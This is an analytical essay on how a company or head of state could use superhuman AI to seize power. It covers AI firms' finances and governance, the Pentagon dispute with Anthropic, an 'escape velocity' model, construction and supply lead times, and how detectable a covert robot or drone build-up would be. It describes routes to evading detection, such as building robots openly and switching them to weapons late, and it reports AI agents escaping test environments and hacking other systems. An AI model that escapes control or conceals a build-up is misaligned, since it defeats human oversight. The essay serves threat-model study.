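A company that sells AI openly doesn't need to hide its money, because its customers, its investors and the officials who sign its contracts know whom they are dealing with. In November 2026, Anthropic raised about $117 billion in one share sale, more than the Medallion fund made from trading between 1988 and 2018. But investors, suppliers and governments can set conditions, so a chief executive can't simply spend the money on an army.

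### Paying for what AI might do

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue doubled roughly every three and a half months over that year, but growth slowed to a doubling about every five and a half months between the second and third quarters. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice. It also reported a net loss of over $80 billion for the first half of the year, but it did not spend that money. The loss arose because the company's rising share price made it revalue notes that were due to turn into shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

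OpenAI loses far more. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). youraireference.pages.dev (2026) gives the size of its last big fundraising, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives Anthropic's:

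| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Latest large fundraising | $117 billion, November 2026 | $122 billion, March 2026 |
| Value of the company at the time | over $1.4 trillion | $852 billion |

Very little of this capital came from what AI already earns. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, and investors valued the company at $1.4 trillion, about 21 times that. Large, established companies often sell for around 20 times their yearly profit. To justify its valuation on that basis, Anthropic would need a profit of $70 billion a year, more than its present revenue. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, and the share sale brought in thirty times that.

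A controller could therefore raise money well before having superhuman AI, as long as investors expected it to arrive. But those expectations can fall quickly. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day. They closed at $88.91 the next day. A company keeps the money it has already raised when its share price falls, but it would get less for any new shares it sold.

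### Computers in other people's buildings

Anthropic has promised most of its future spending to suppliers of computing. These commitments total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Amodei has said the company must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce, and that it plans for growth near the low end of its expected range.

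Anthropic has plenty of spare cash for now. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so afterwards the company could have paid the first year's bills more than three times over. But from October 2027 to the end of 2030, the payments average about 1.7 times its present yearly revenue, and some agreements require payment even for idle computers. A chief executive could divert a few billion dollars in 2027 without missing a payment, though the auditors would probably notice. By 2029, the company would need either much higher revenue or more money from investors just to make its agreed payments.

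AI companies also rent much of what they spend the money on. In October, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic rents one data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A landlord who suspected a plot could give that notice, or could call the police and cut the power the same day.

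Several of Anthropic's suppliers now own part of the company. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale. Anthropic will pay some of this money back to them for chips and computing. Zinner points out that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion replaced financing that Google and AMD had already promised. The suppliers' shares carry no general vote, but they give the suppliers a strong reason to watch how Anthropic spends their money.

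### Who can spend Anthropic's money

A company owns the capital it raises, so a chief executive who wants to use it to gain power needs other people's consent or ignorance. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026) sets out ownership rules that give public shareholders almost no say and divide power among the founders, a trust and, on a few matters, the employees.

A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who cannot hold a financial interest in the AI company, elects the other four. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones.

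Amodei can't vote the founders' share alone. If a majority of the founders don't agree, the share follows the public's votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even if every other founder supports him, the trust's directors hold a majority on the board and can dismiss him as chief executive.

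That majority may be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board shortly before the filing. One of the trust's four seats was empty, so the trust and the shareholders had each chosen three directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic for a long time, and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

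OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors backed Altman, and he returned within five days. A popular chief executive can thus overcome a formal check with the help of allies. But the same staff would be an obstacle to an unpopular plan such as a coup, which would need them to support it as eagerly as they had supported Altman. If a company had replaced most of its staff with AI, its chief executive would lose this support but would also no longer face this obstacle.

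Founders also have personal fortunes. Lichtenberg reports that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave $4 billion. At $100,000 each, that would pay for 40,000 humanoid robots, about two and a half times the number the world made in 2025. No board has to approve a founder's private purchases. But American law requires directors and senior executives to report sales of their company's shares within two business days, so observers would at least know that a founder had raised a lot of cash.

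### Buying political influence

AI companies' political spending has been modest by their own standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025. More has gone to campaign groups. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million that year. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

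The AI industry has had mixed results in politics. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws that much of the industry had wanted. California and New York then passed safety laws for frontier AI developers. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it had failed to get from Congress. But the order can't repeal a state law, and the next president can cancel it. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026) describes a dramatic backlash against AI in the 2026 midterm elections.

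The cryptocurrency industry shows that money can achieve more than this. Its main campaign group, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the Senate's banking committee, who lost his seat in 2024. The following summer, Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry supported. Brown might have lost anyway, since Ohio was voting heavily Republican, but his defeat could still discourage other politicians from opposing the industry.

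AI companies could afford to fund a hundred super PACs the size of Fairshake. They are less likely to agree on what to support, since Anthropic and OpenAI's president have already funded opposing sides. An AI company's support can also hurt a candidate among voters who dislike AI. Campaign money buys favourable laws and access to officials, which help a company grow and may delay regulatory intervention, but a legislator who votes for light regulation has not agreed to obey the donor.

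### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious clash so far between a government and a frontier AI company began in July 2025, when Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. The two sides later failed to agree on terms of use, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

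In late February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, with six months for the military to phase it out. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. It relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts:

- **March:** a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation.
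- **April:** the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other while the case continued.
- **August 27:** the San Francisco court ruled that the designation before it was unlawful retaliation, a date given in *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).
- **September 25:** the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
- **October 13:** Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case again.

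On September 25, the majority of a D.C. Circuit panel accepted that continuing to build Claude into military systems posed a national-security risk, and held that a government purchasing law let the defence secretary act at once. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, objecting that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

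Anthropic lost a customer in the dispute, with little visible harm to its growth. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the quarter when the Pentagon acted to $17.0 billion two quarters later. Even losing a full $200 million a year would reduce its present revenue by only 0.3%, and investors gave it $117 billion eight weeks after it lost in the appeals court. The designation might have been far more damaging if it had covered all the business of Anthropic's suppliers and customers, rather than only their work for the Pentagon.

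The dispute is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants states to restrain AI companies. The company was refusing to help build fully autonomous weapons, which a head of state would need to do without soldiers. The Pentagon had lawful reasons for wanting unrestricted use, and there is no sign that it was planning a coup. But the measures it used would work just as well against a supplier that refused to make weapons loyal to one person.

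In 2026, the government also intervened in the release of a model, putting a temporary export control on Claude Fable 5 after learning of a possible way round its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and stood to lose a lot from the restriction, so its warning suggests that a company's owners may not keep its secrets.

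The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's present revenue. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which would probably hurt the company more.

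### Escape velocity

Whether such responses could stop a company depends on how fast it is growing. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a simple model in which an actor becomes unstoppable if it passes a self-sustaining level of power before others recognize the threat, coordinate and act. The essay calls that level *escape velocity*.

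The essay responded to a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and two people from Anthropic, Amodei and Sholto Douglas, about whether AI would leave a single dominant company. It tries to explain why some people at Anthropic find this plausible. If AI can do most work, a start-up can no longer beat a much larger company by being cleverer or more agile, because the larger company can run more agents. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up AI development, and Amodei has suggested that yearly revenue could reach $1 trillion within one or two years. At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic would reach that figure in about 21 months.

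A commenter adds that copies of one company's AI may cooperate better with each other than with a rival's AI. Organizations have usually become clumsy as they grew, and such cooperation could remove much of that clumsiness.

The model is easy to put into numbers. As with a stock of robots, the time an actor needs is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. It escapes if its opponents need longer than that to respond:

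| Growth in power needed | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 16 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 100 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

A coalition that needs two and a half years to respond would be in time to stop an actor that has to grow 100-fold, unless it grew at the fastest of these speeds, but too late to stop one that has to grow only fourfold. The essay's historical cases fit this pattern. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all won at first because they moved faster than their enemies could coordinate, and lost after their expansion slowed. The threat from Germany eventually united even the United States and the Soviet Union.

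Anthropic's record supports the claim about speed. Seven months passed between the Pentagon's designation and the appeals court's ruling, and the company's quarterly revenue more than tripled in roughly that time. But the defence secretary's designation took effect immediately, while Anthropic had to sue and wait for a ruling. A government that already has the legal power to act can do so without the slow work of building a coalition.

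Deciding what to measure is the harder problem. The essay proposes tracking companies' yearly revenue and countries' shares of AI computing. If Anthropic's revenue kept doubling every five and a half months, it would match the US government's yearly spending of about $7 trillion in three years. But a bank can freeze a company's accounts on a court's order, and the owner of a data centre can shut it down. A company's power isn't self-sustaining while others can cut off its money and computing. A company that rents its computers and has no armed force is still far below escape velocity, and several more doublings of revenue wouldn't change that unless it also bought factories, power stations and weapons.

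The essay also cites signs of resistance, including a price war started by Meta and an informal alliance of large AI companies in favour of open models. It treats Anthropic's success in its disputes with the government as evidence that the company may be in an unprecedented position. The September ruling weakens that evidence, and so does OpenAI's recovery, since its author concedes in the comments that if the two companies stay level, the dominant group would most likely be a part of the US government together with a few developers.

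The East India Company, which the essay mentions only in passing, is a closer precedent than Napoleon. Investors in London supplied its capital, and profits from trade and later taxation paid for a private army. By the early nineteenth century this army had more than 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and the company ruled much of the subcontinent. Parliament tightened its control in stages from 1773 onwards, but took over the government of India only in 1858, after a large part of the company's army had rebelled. So a company acquired money, allies and hardware largely in the open, and its home state was slow to take them away. But the company took about a century and a half to become a territorial power, and it conquered distant states rather than the one that had granted its charter.

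### Sabotage by rival states

Foreign governments might act without waiting for a coalition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would fear a state on its way to dominating the world through AI, because it might succeed and leave them defenceless, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They expect rivals to spy on the project and then sabotage it, at first covertly, for example by hacking the computers or the power supply. If that failed, rivals could bomb the data centres. Because each side could do this to the other, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think neither would dare make an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

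If they are right, a response would take much less time, because one frightened government can act alone. Large data centres would also be a weakness. Most of Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments will go into buildings that satellites can photograph and nobody can move.

There are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a controller. A rival has to judge from outside how close a project is to superhuman AI, which is hard if the difference between a project that is close and one that isn't lies in software. Bombing another nuclear power's territory could start the war that the attacker hoped to avoid, so a government would be tempted to wait for better evidence until it was too late. Hacking is less dangerous but may delay the project by only weeks, and destroying computers would leave any copies of a finished model stored elsewhere.

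The argument is also less reassuring for the controller's own country than for others. A president who used AI to abolish elections at home while reassuring foreign governments would threaten them less than one who sought to rule the world. Some governments might welcome a rival weakened by internal conflict. A company that wanted to overthrow its own government could expect even less foreign attention, unless its data centres were already targets because of the country they were in.

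### When the state needs its supplier

A government that depends on an AI company may be unable to punish it. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. By June, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government can't quickly build its own replacement. Segal notes that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-military AI research in fiscal year 2025.

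How much this weakens the government depends on how long it would take to switch suppliers. Trump's six-month phase-out gives a rough idea of the delay in 2026, which was tolerable because other suppliers were available. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. As long as two or three companies have models of similar quality, a government can drop one and lose little. If one company had a long lead, dropping it would mean fighting with worse intelligence and weaker cyber defences than an enemy might have. Officials would then have a defensible reason to give the company what it wanted.

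A government that depends on AI companies may also try to control them. The Cairo Review article lists military dependence among the reasons Washington might demand assured access to models and the right to override their makers. In the article's forecast, the government would first see models before release, then approve some uses, and later move to classified projects and priority over a company's computing. It would nationalize companies outright only in a crisis. A 2026 executive order set up the first stage as a voluntary scheme, in which companies can give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. China already steers its AI companies through licensing, procurement and party channels, so the head of a Chinese company would have much less room to act independently than the head of an American one.

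A chief executive can therefore exploit the government's dependence on a model for only a limited time. When the government has barely begun to use the model, the company can't threaten much by withdrawing it. Once the armed forces can't function without it, the government has strong reasons to station its own people inside the company. The chief executive's best chance to exploit the dependence comes between these two stages, and would improve if officials mistook the growing dependence for an ordinary purchase.

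Government control would make it harder for a company head to seize power, but a head of state might still do so. What a head of state mainly lacks is exclusive access to the strongest AI and machines that obey illegal orders. Taking over the leading AI company in an emergency would provide the access and a good start on the machines.

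## Construction times and the difficulty of hiding a build-up

A head of state who took over the leading AI company would still have to wait for most of the machines. In 2026, a large gas turbine arrives about five years after a buyer orders it. Small attack drones arrive much sooner. The Pentagon received its first few thousand about three months after placing orders. How long a controller must avoid interference depends on which machines the plan needs and how much superhuman AI could shorten the wait. The risk of interference also depends on whether people who saw the machines would understand what they were for.

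### Factories, turbines and transformers

Chip factories are slow to build. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 of them took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Chinese factories took an average of 675 days in the 2010s, when China built four times as many as the United States.

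Design and permits add more time. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives estimates from Exyte, an engineering firm that builds chip factories. An American project takes 14 months for design and permits, then 24 for construction. In Taiwan, these stages take 6 and 13 months. Taiwanese crews work round the clock, and an Exyte executive told Semiconductor Digest that they are experienced enough to work from drawings with half the detail Western builders expect.

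Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* counts Taiwan's 19 months only up to handover, after which the owner may still have to install and test about 2,000 production tools. VerWey's averages for the 2010s, 30 months in the United States and 21 in Taiwan, are about six to eight months longer than Exyte's construction times, which suggests that installation and testing take about that long.

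Memory chips come from the same kind of factory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the memory that advanced AI computers use, so a buyer they turn away has to wait for someone to build a new plant. Even a working plant takes about three months to turn a blank wafer into finished chips.

Data centres are somewhat faster to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a build time of about two years for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Large American sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI assumes that installing and connecting the computers takes another 150 days after the roof is on.

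The power supply can take longer to obtain than the building takes to construct. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives a five-year delivery time for gas turbines. In Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026), Siemens Energy says its production is sold out and that it is filling orders for 2030 and 2031.

Most of that time is spent waiting in a queue for gas turbines. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports backlogs of 116 gigawatts at GE Vernova, 69 at Siemens Energy and 35 at Mitsubishi. The whole industry can make only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, according to an estimate in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*, so the three backlogs together equal more than three years of world output.

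Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, have a similar queue. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. Power Magazine reports that it was 128 weeks for power transformers by mid-2025, and pv magazine (2026) reports that it can now reach four years for the largest units. If a manufacturer could design, build and test a transformer within 50 weeks in 2021, about 78 of the 128 weeks are spent waiting in the queue.

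The stages compare roughly as follows:

| | Design and permits | Queue for equipment | Building | Installing and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory, United States | 14 months | Overlaps with building | 24 months | About 6 months |
| Chip factory, Taiwan | 6 months | Overlaps with building | 13 months | About 8 months |
| Data centre, up to 1 gigawatt | Varies by site | Up to 5 years for its own turbines | 1 to 3.6 years, including installation | About 5 months per building |
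| Large gas turbine | Standard models | 3 years or more | Up to 2 years | Included in building |
| Power transformer | Included in building | About 18 months | About 12 months | Included in building |

These waits are much longer than the six months for buildings in Binder's growth model, partly because he leaves out queues.

More thinking would shorten the design stage the most. An AI could also produce flawless permit applications within hours, but officials would still have to read them, and the law often requires a public comment period. A head of state could suspend such rules, whereas a company would have to lobby for an exemption. During construction, an AI could schedule crews and deliveries better and find mistakes before anyone pours concrete. Exyte already recommends testing a digital copy of a factory during design to find problems before construction.

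A queue is different because the time passes before anyone starts work on the order. A clever buyer can pay for an earlier place, look for used equipment or choose a design that needs no turbine. These options help that buyer, but they don't increase the number of turbines in the world.

### What is left after unlimited thinking

A simple formula gives the shortest possible time. Let *F* be the part of a project that no amount of thinking can shorten, *C* the part that it can, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up *C*. The total time is then

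*T* = *F* + *C*/*s*

As *s* grows, *T* approaches *F*. For a project that now takes 30 months:

| Share that AI can compress | Sped up 2 times | Sped up 10 times | Sped up without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.5 months | 5.7 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 22.5 months | 16.5 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 27 months | 24.6 months | 24 months |

As with the weapons programme that had to wait two years for tests, extra speed soon makes little difference. If half of the project's time can't be shortened, going from a tenfold to an unlimited speed-up on the rest saves only six weeks.

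An American chip factory takes about 44 months to complete if the stages follow one another. If AI eliminated the time spent on design and permits, and halved the time spent on building, installing and testing, the total would fall to 15 months. Halving construction time is a guess, but not an extreme one, since Taiwanese builders already take 13 months to do what takes American builders 24.

The formula treats a project as a single chain of tasks, but many tasks run at the same time. If a building takes 12 months and its transformer takes 30, finishing the building in a week doesn't make the project open any sooner. The opening date depends on the longest chain of tasks, which for projects that need a lot of power in 2026 usually includes getting the electrical equipment. An AI that was excellent at architecture could therefore make almost no difference to when a data centre opened.

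The best objection to the bound is that *F* is fixed only for a particular way of doing the job. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days, after being told that it would take two years. It moved into an empty factory in Memphis and brought in mobile gas generators, so it didn't have to construct a building or wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed turbines before it had permits. A superhuman planner should be very good at finding such shortcuts. But they depend on empty buildings, spare generators and officials who don't object at once, all of which are in limited supply, so the second hundred such projects would go more slowly than the first hundred.

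The bound is most useful for things with no close substitute. Nobody can move a chip factory into an old warehouse, because production requires extremely clean air and a floor that hardly vibrates. A controller who needs new chips should expect to wait more than a year, however clever the AI is, but one who can use existing chips may wait only a few months.

### Robots and drones in 2025 and 2026

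Analysts disagree about how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in 2025. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 (Werner, *Omdia*), and another firm, IDC, counted about 18,000, according to CGTN (2026). Denain and Rivière estimate 16,000.

Manufacturers matched or passed those totals in the first half of 2026 alone. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments at about 19,100, while Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts them above 22,000. TechNode also gives forecasts of 60,000 for the full year and 500,000 by 2030. At that rate, shipments would double about every 16 months, a little slower than the yearly doubling in the growth models.

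Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research finds that 13% went to manufacturing, 5% to logistics, and more than 60% to entertainment, data collection and research. TechNode counts more than 70% as industrial or commercial, but that category can include robots that entertain shoppers. A controller who wanted 10,000 humanoids this year would need a sixth of forecast output, mostly from Chinese companies, and the machines would still be poor at delicate manual work.

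Drones are available in far larger numbers. President Zelensky announced in July that Ukraine now makes 10 million a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Sceptics doubted him when he first promised one million. Most of the drones are small and cheap, and many of their parts come from China, but Ukraine built up this industry within a few years of war.

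The United States has far fewer drones than Ukraine despite its much larger economy. In March, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that military units would receive 30,000 small attack drones within five months. By June, the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 and suppliers had shipped about 3,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Military inspectors had accepted only 1,040 of them. The technology is much the same as Ukraine's, so most of the gap must come from how the two countries buy drones. The Pentagon ran a contest among 25 vendors, required domestic production and inspected the drones it received.

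The Pentagon's programme has a total budget of $1.1 billion for more than 300,000 drones, or less than $4,000 each. At that price, a few thousand drones, the number in Forethought's coup scenario, would cost under $20 million, and they would take months to make. Lead times give hardly any protection against a plan that needs so few drones, though laws on who may own weapons give more.

### How fast American industry converted

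In the Second World War, the US government had almost unlimited money for aircraft and could override most local objections. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* reports that output rose from 921 warplanes in 1939 to 96,318 in 1944, doubling about every nine months.

The 1939 starting figure makes the growth look faster than it was, because American factories also made thousands of civilian planes that year and so already had designers, workers and tools. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts total output in 1939 at just under 6,000 planes and reports that it doubled in each of the next three years. Growth from 6,000 planes to 96,318 in 1944 is a doubling every 15 months. Planes were also much bigger by 1944, so counting them understates the growth in output. By weight, output grew 64-fold, doubling every ten months.

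Growth was slow at first, even after President Roosevelt called in May 1940 for 50,000 planes a year. A hundred days later, the military had ordered only 343, because Congress was still arguing over profit limits and tax rules. Earlier orders from Britain and France had paid for factory extensions, which probably saved the Americans about a year.

Buildings were rarely the slowest part. Contractors finished some factories in 30 days, but then had to fill them with machine tools. When Ford agreed to make aircraft engines, it had only a tenth of the tools it needed. It also had to redraw the B-24 bomber, because the existing drawings covered about 80% of the plane and contradicted one another. Ford broke ground on its bomber plant at Willow Run in spring 1941, finished its first bomber there in autumn 1942, and reached its planned rate of about one an hour only in 1944.

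Superhuman AI could have saved a lot of this time. It could have redrawn the bomber in a day, designed the tools, and told each supplier what to make first. But it could not have produced the machine tools, whose output the country had to increase about 50-fold, or the aluminium, which needed new smelters. Shortages moved from factories and tools to materials and then to workers, so removing one mostly exposed the next. Robots would help with the shortage of workers only if they had already been built.

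A humanoid robot is simpler than a bomber. The B-25 had about 165,000 parts, while a car of the time had about 5,000. Denain and Rivière allow six to ten months for converting a car plant to make robots, so their figure is believable for a national effort with good AI. Judging by Willow Run, the plant would then need at least as long again to reach full output.

This conversion was easy to see. The president announced the targets in public, and aircraft factories employed nearly a million people by 1943. A head of state with a foreign enemy can build up forces openly and expect public support. Citizens would find it hard to tell whether their leader also meant to use those forces at home.

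### Signs that outsiders can detect

Large AI data centres are very hard to hide. A site like Stargate Abilene uses as much electricity as Seattle, and nearly all of it turns into heat. The chips sit so close together that the cooling equipment has to be outdoors. Epoch AI looks for large fans on or beside a building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then estimates the site's power from the number and size of the fans. Where another figure was available for comparison, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of it.

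They have also found sites by accident, coming across Amazon and Microsoft data centres in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. In Mississippi, they knew only the county, so they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognized the shape of Amazon's buildings. Permits help too, because owners have to apply to use diesel generators, which pollute the air. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check, since public lists of data centres vary in accuracy.

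Even so, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in sites that nobody has tried to hide but the researchers haven't catalogued. But they can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard design has no obvious outdoor fans even though one building can hold tens of thousands of chips. They also often can't tell who is using the computers. Satellite images wouldn't show that an executive had diverted part of a known data centre to a secret project.

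Epoch AI calls the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt", because a data centre is much harder to conceal than the atomic bomb project was. That project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and built whole towns, but there were no satellites, wartime censors controlled the press, and most of the workers didn't know what they were making. Germany and Japan never found out, but the Soviet Union did, mainly through spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also grew suspicious in 1942 when he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A company that suddenly stopped releasing models or publishing research might attract the same suspicion today.

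Iran tried to hide something much smaller. Its enrichment plant at Fordow lies inside a mountain and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need little electricity. Western intelligence agencies discovered it anyway, and the American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009, before it was running. Exposure alone didn't stop the plant from opening. Iran began enriching uranium there about two years later, and the United States did not bomb the site until 2025.

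Ukraine's drone makers are a more worrying precedent. They produce millions of drones a year in scattered workshops, even though Russia searches for the workshops and bombs those it finds. A drone workshop needs little power and looks like any other small business. The Ukrainian makers have the support of their government and neighbours, which a conspiracy would lack, but their success shows that this kind of production is hard to detect by satellite.

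Robots fall between drones and data centres in how hard they are to hide. If a humanoid uses half a kilowatt, 10,000 of them need five megawatts, or 0.5% of the power a gigawatt data centre uses. The factory that makes them would be large but look much like any other.

Suppliers' records may reveal more about a build-up than photographs. Three companies hold most of the turbine orders, and by TechNode's count two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped three-quarters of all humanoids in the first half of 2026. Anyone who bought thousands of humanoids would be one of their biggest customers. According to VerWey, the most advanced chipmaking machine, sold only by the Dutch company ASML, travels in 40 freight containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A buyer could split orders among front companies, but a supplier that installs and repairs its machines usually knows where they are.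 The supplier may not tell anyone, though, especially if the buyer is a good customer in a friendly country.

### Factories without witnesses

Construction and manufacturing still require many people. Stargate Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and a large chip factory takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour to build, or 15,000 to 20,000 people working for a year. If robots replaced these workers, far fewer people could report the project.

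A factory run without human workers would still give off heat and need power lines and trucks. Drivers, grid engineers, fire inspectors and neighbours would see the site from outside, and a huge factory with an empty car park might make them curious. The first such factory would also need human builders.

Workers matter most as witnesses when a factory changes what it makes. Employees who assemble warehouse robots have nothing to report until the design changes, but they are then the first to notice. If a factory has no staff, governments could instead rely on surprise inspections and on production and software records that the owner can't alter. These measures would cost little compared with the factory, and would be far easier to introduce before such factories became common.

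In Forethought's scenario, the company builds its robots openly and hides only the final switch to weapons. If building them takes three years and the switch takes two weeks, observers get only two weeks of clear evidence that something is wrong. A secret arms factory might take one year to build, but anyone who found it during that year would know it was illegal. The slower, open route could therefore be safer for the controller.

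Germany did something similar after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles forbade it to have an air force, so it trained pilots in civilian flying schools and developed bombers that it could pass off as airliners or mail planes. Foreign governments knew a good deal about this but didn't stop it, and in 1935 Germany announced its new air force.

How quickly a civilian robot could become a weapon depends on whether it needs only new software or also weapons and explosives. New software can reach every robot within hours. Weapons and explosives are physical goods with their own makers, licences and records. Even the Pentagon held a separate competition to find companies that could supply explosive payloads for its drones. Governments already know how to monitor the supply of weapons and explosives. They are much less prepared to monitor who can send new instructions to a million robots,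 which will matter more once robots can handle equipment made for people.

### Taking over machines that already exist

The fastest way to get hardware is to take control of someone else's. This would let a controller avoid waiting for permits, queues and construction, because armed forces or ordinary customers would already have the hardware. How much hardware a controller could gain this way depends on how far armed forces have automated.

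Taking over existing machines would yield little at present. A fighter jet needs fuel and a runway, as well as a pilot, mechanics and runway staff, who can all refuse to help. The drones that the Pentagon is buying are "first-person view" models, which a human pilot steers through a camera. Someone who gained control of their software could perhaps ground them, which might matter in a coup, but could not easily turn them into an obedient force. Humanoid robots would be no more useful, since there are only tens of thousands of them worldwide, scattered among laboratories, shops and factories, and their owners can switch them off.

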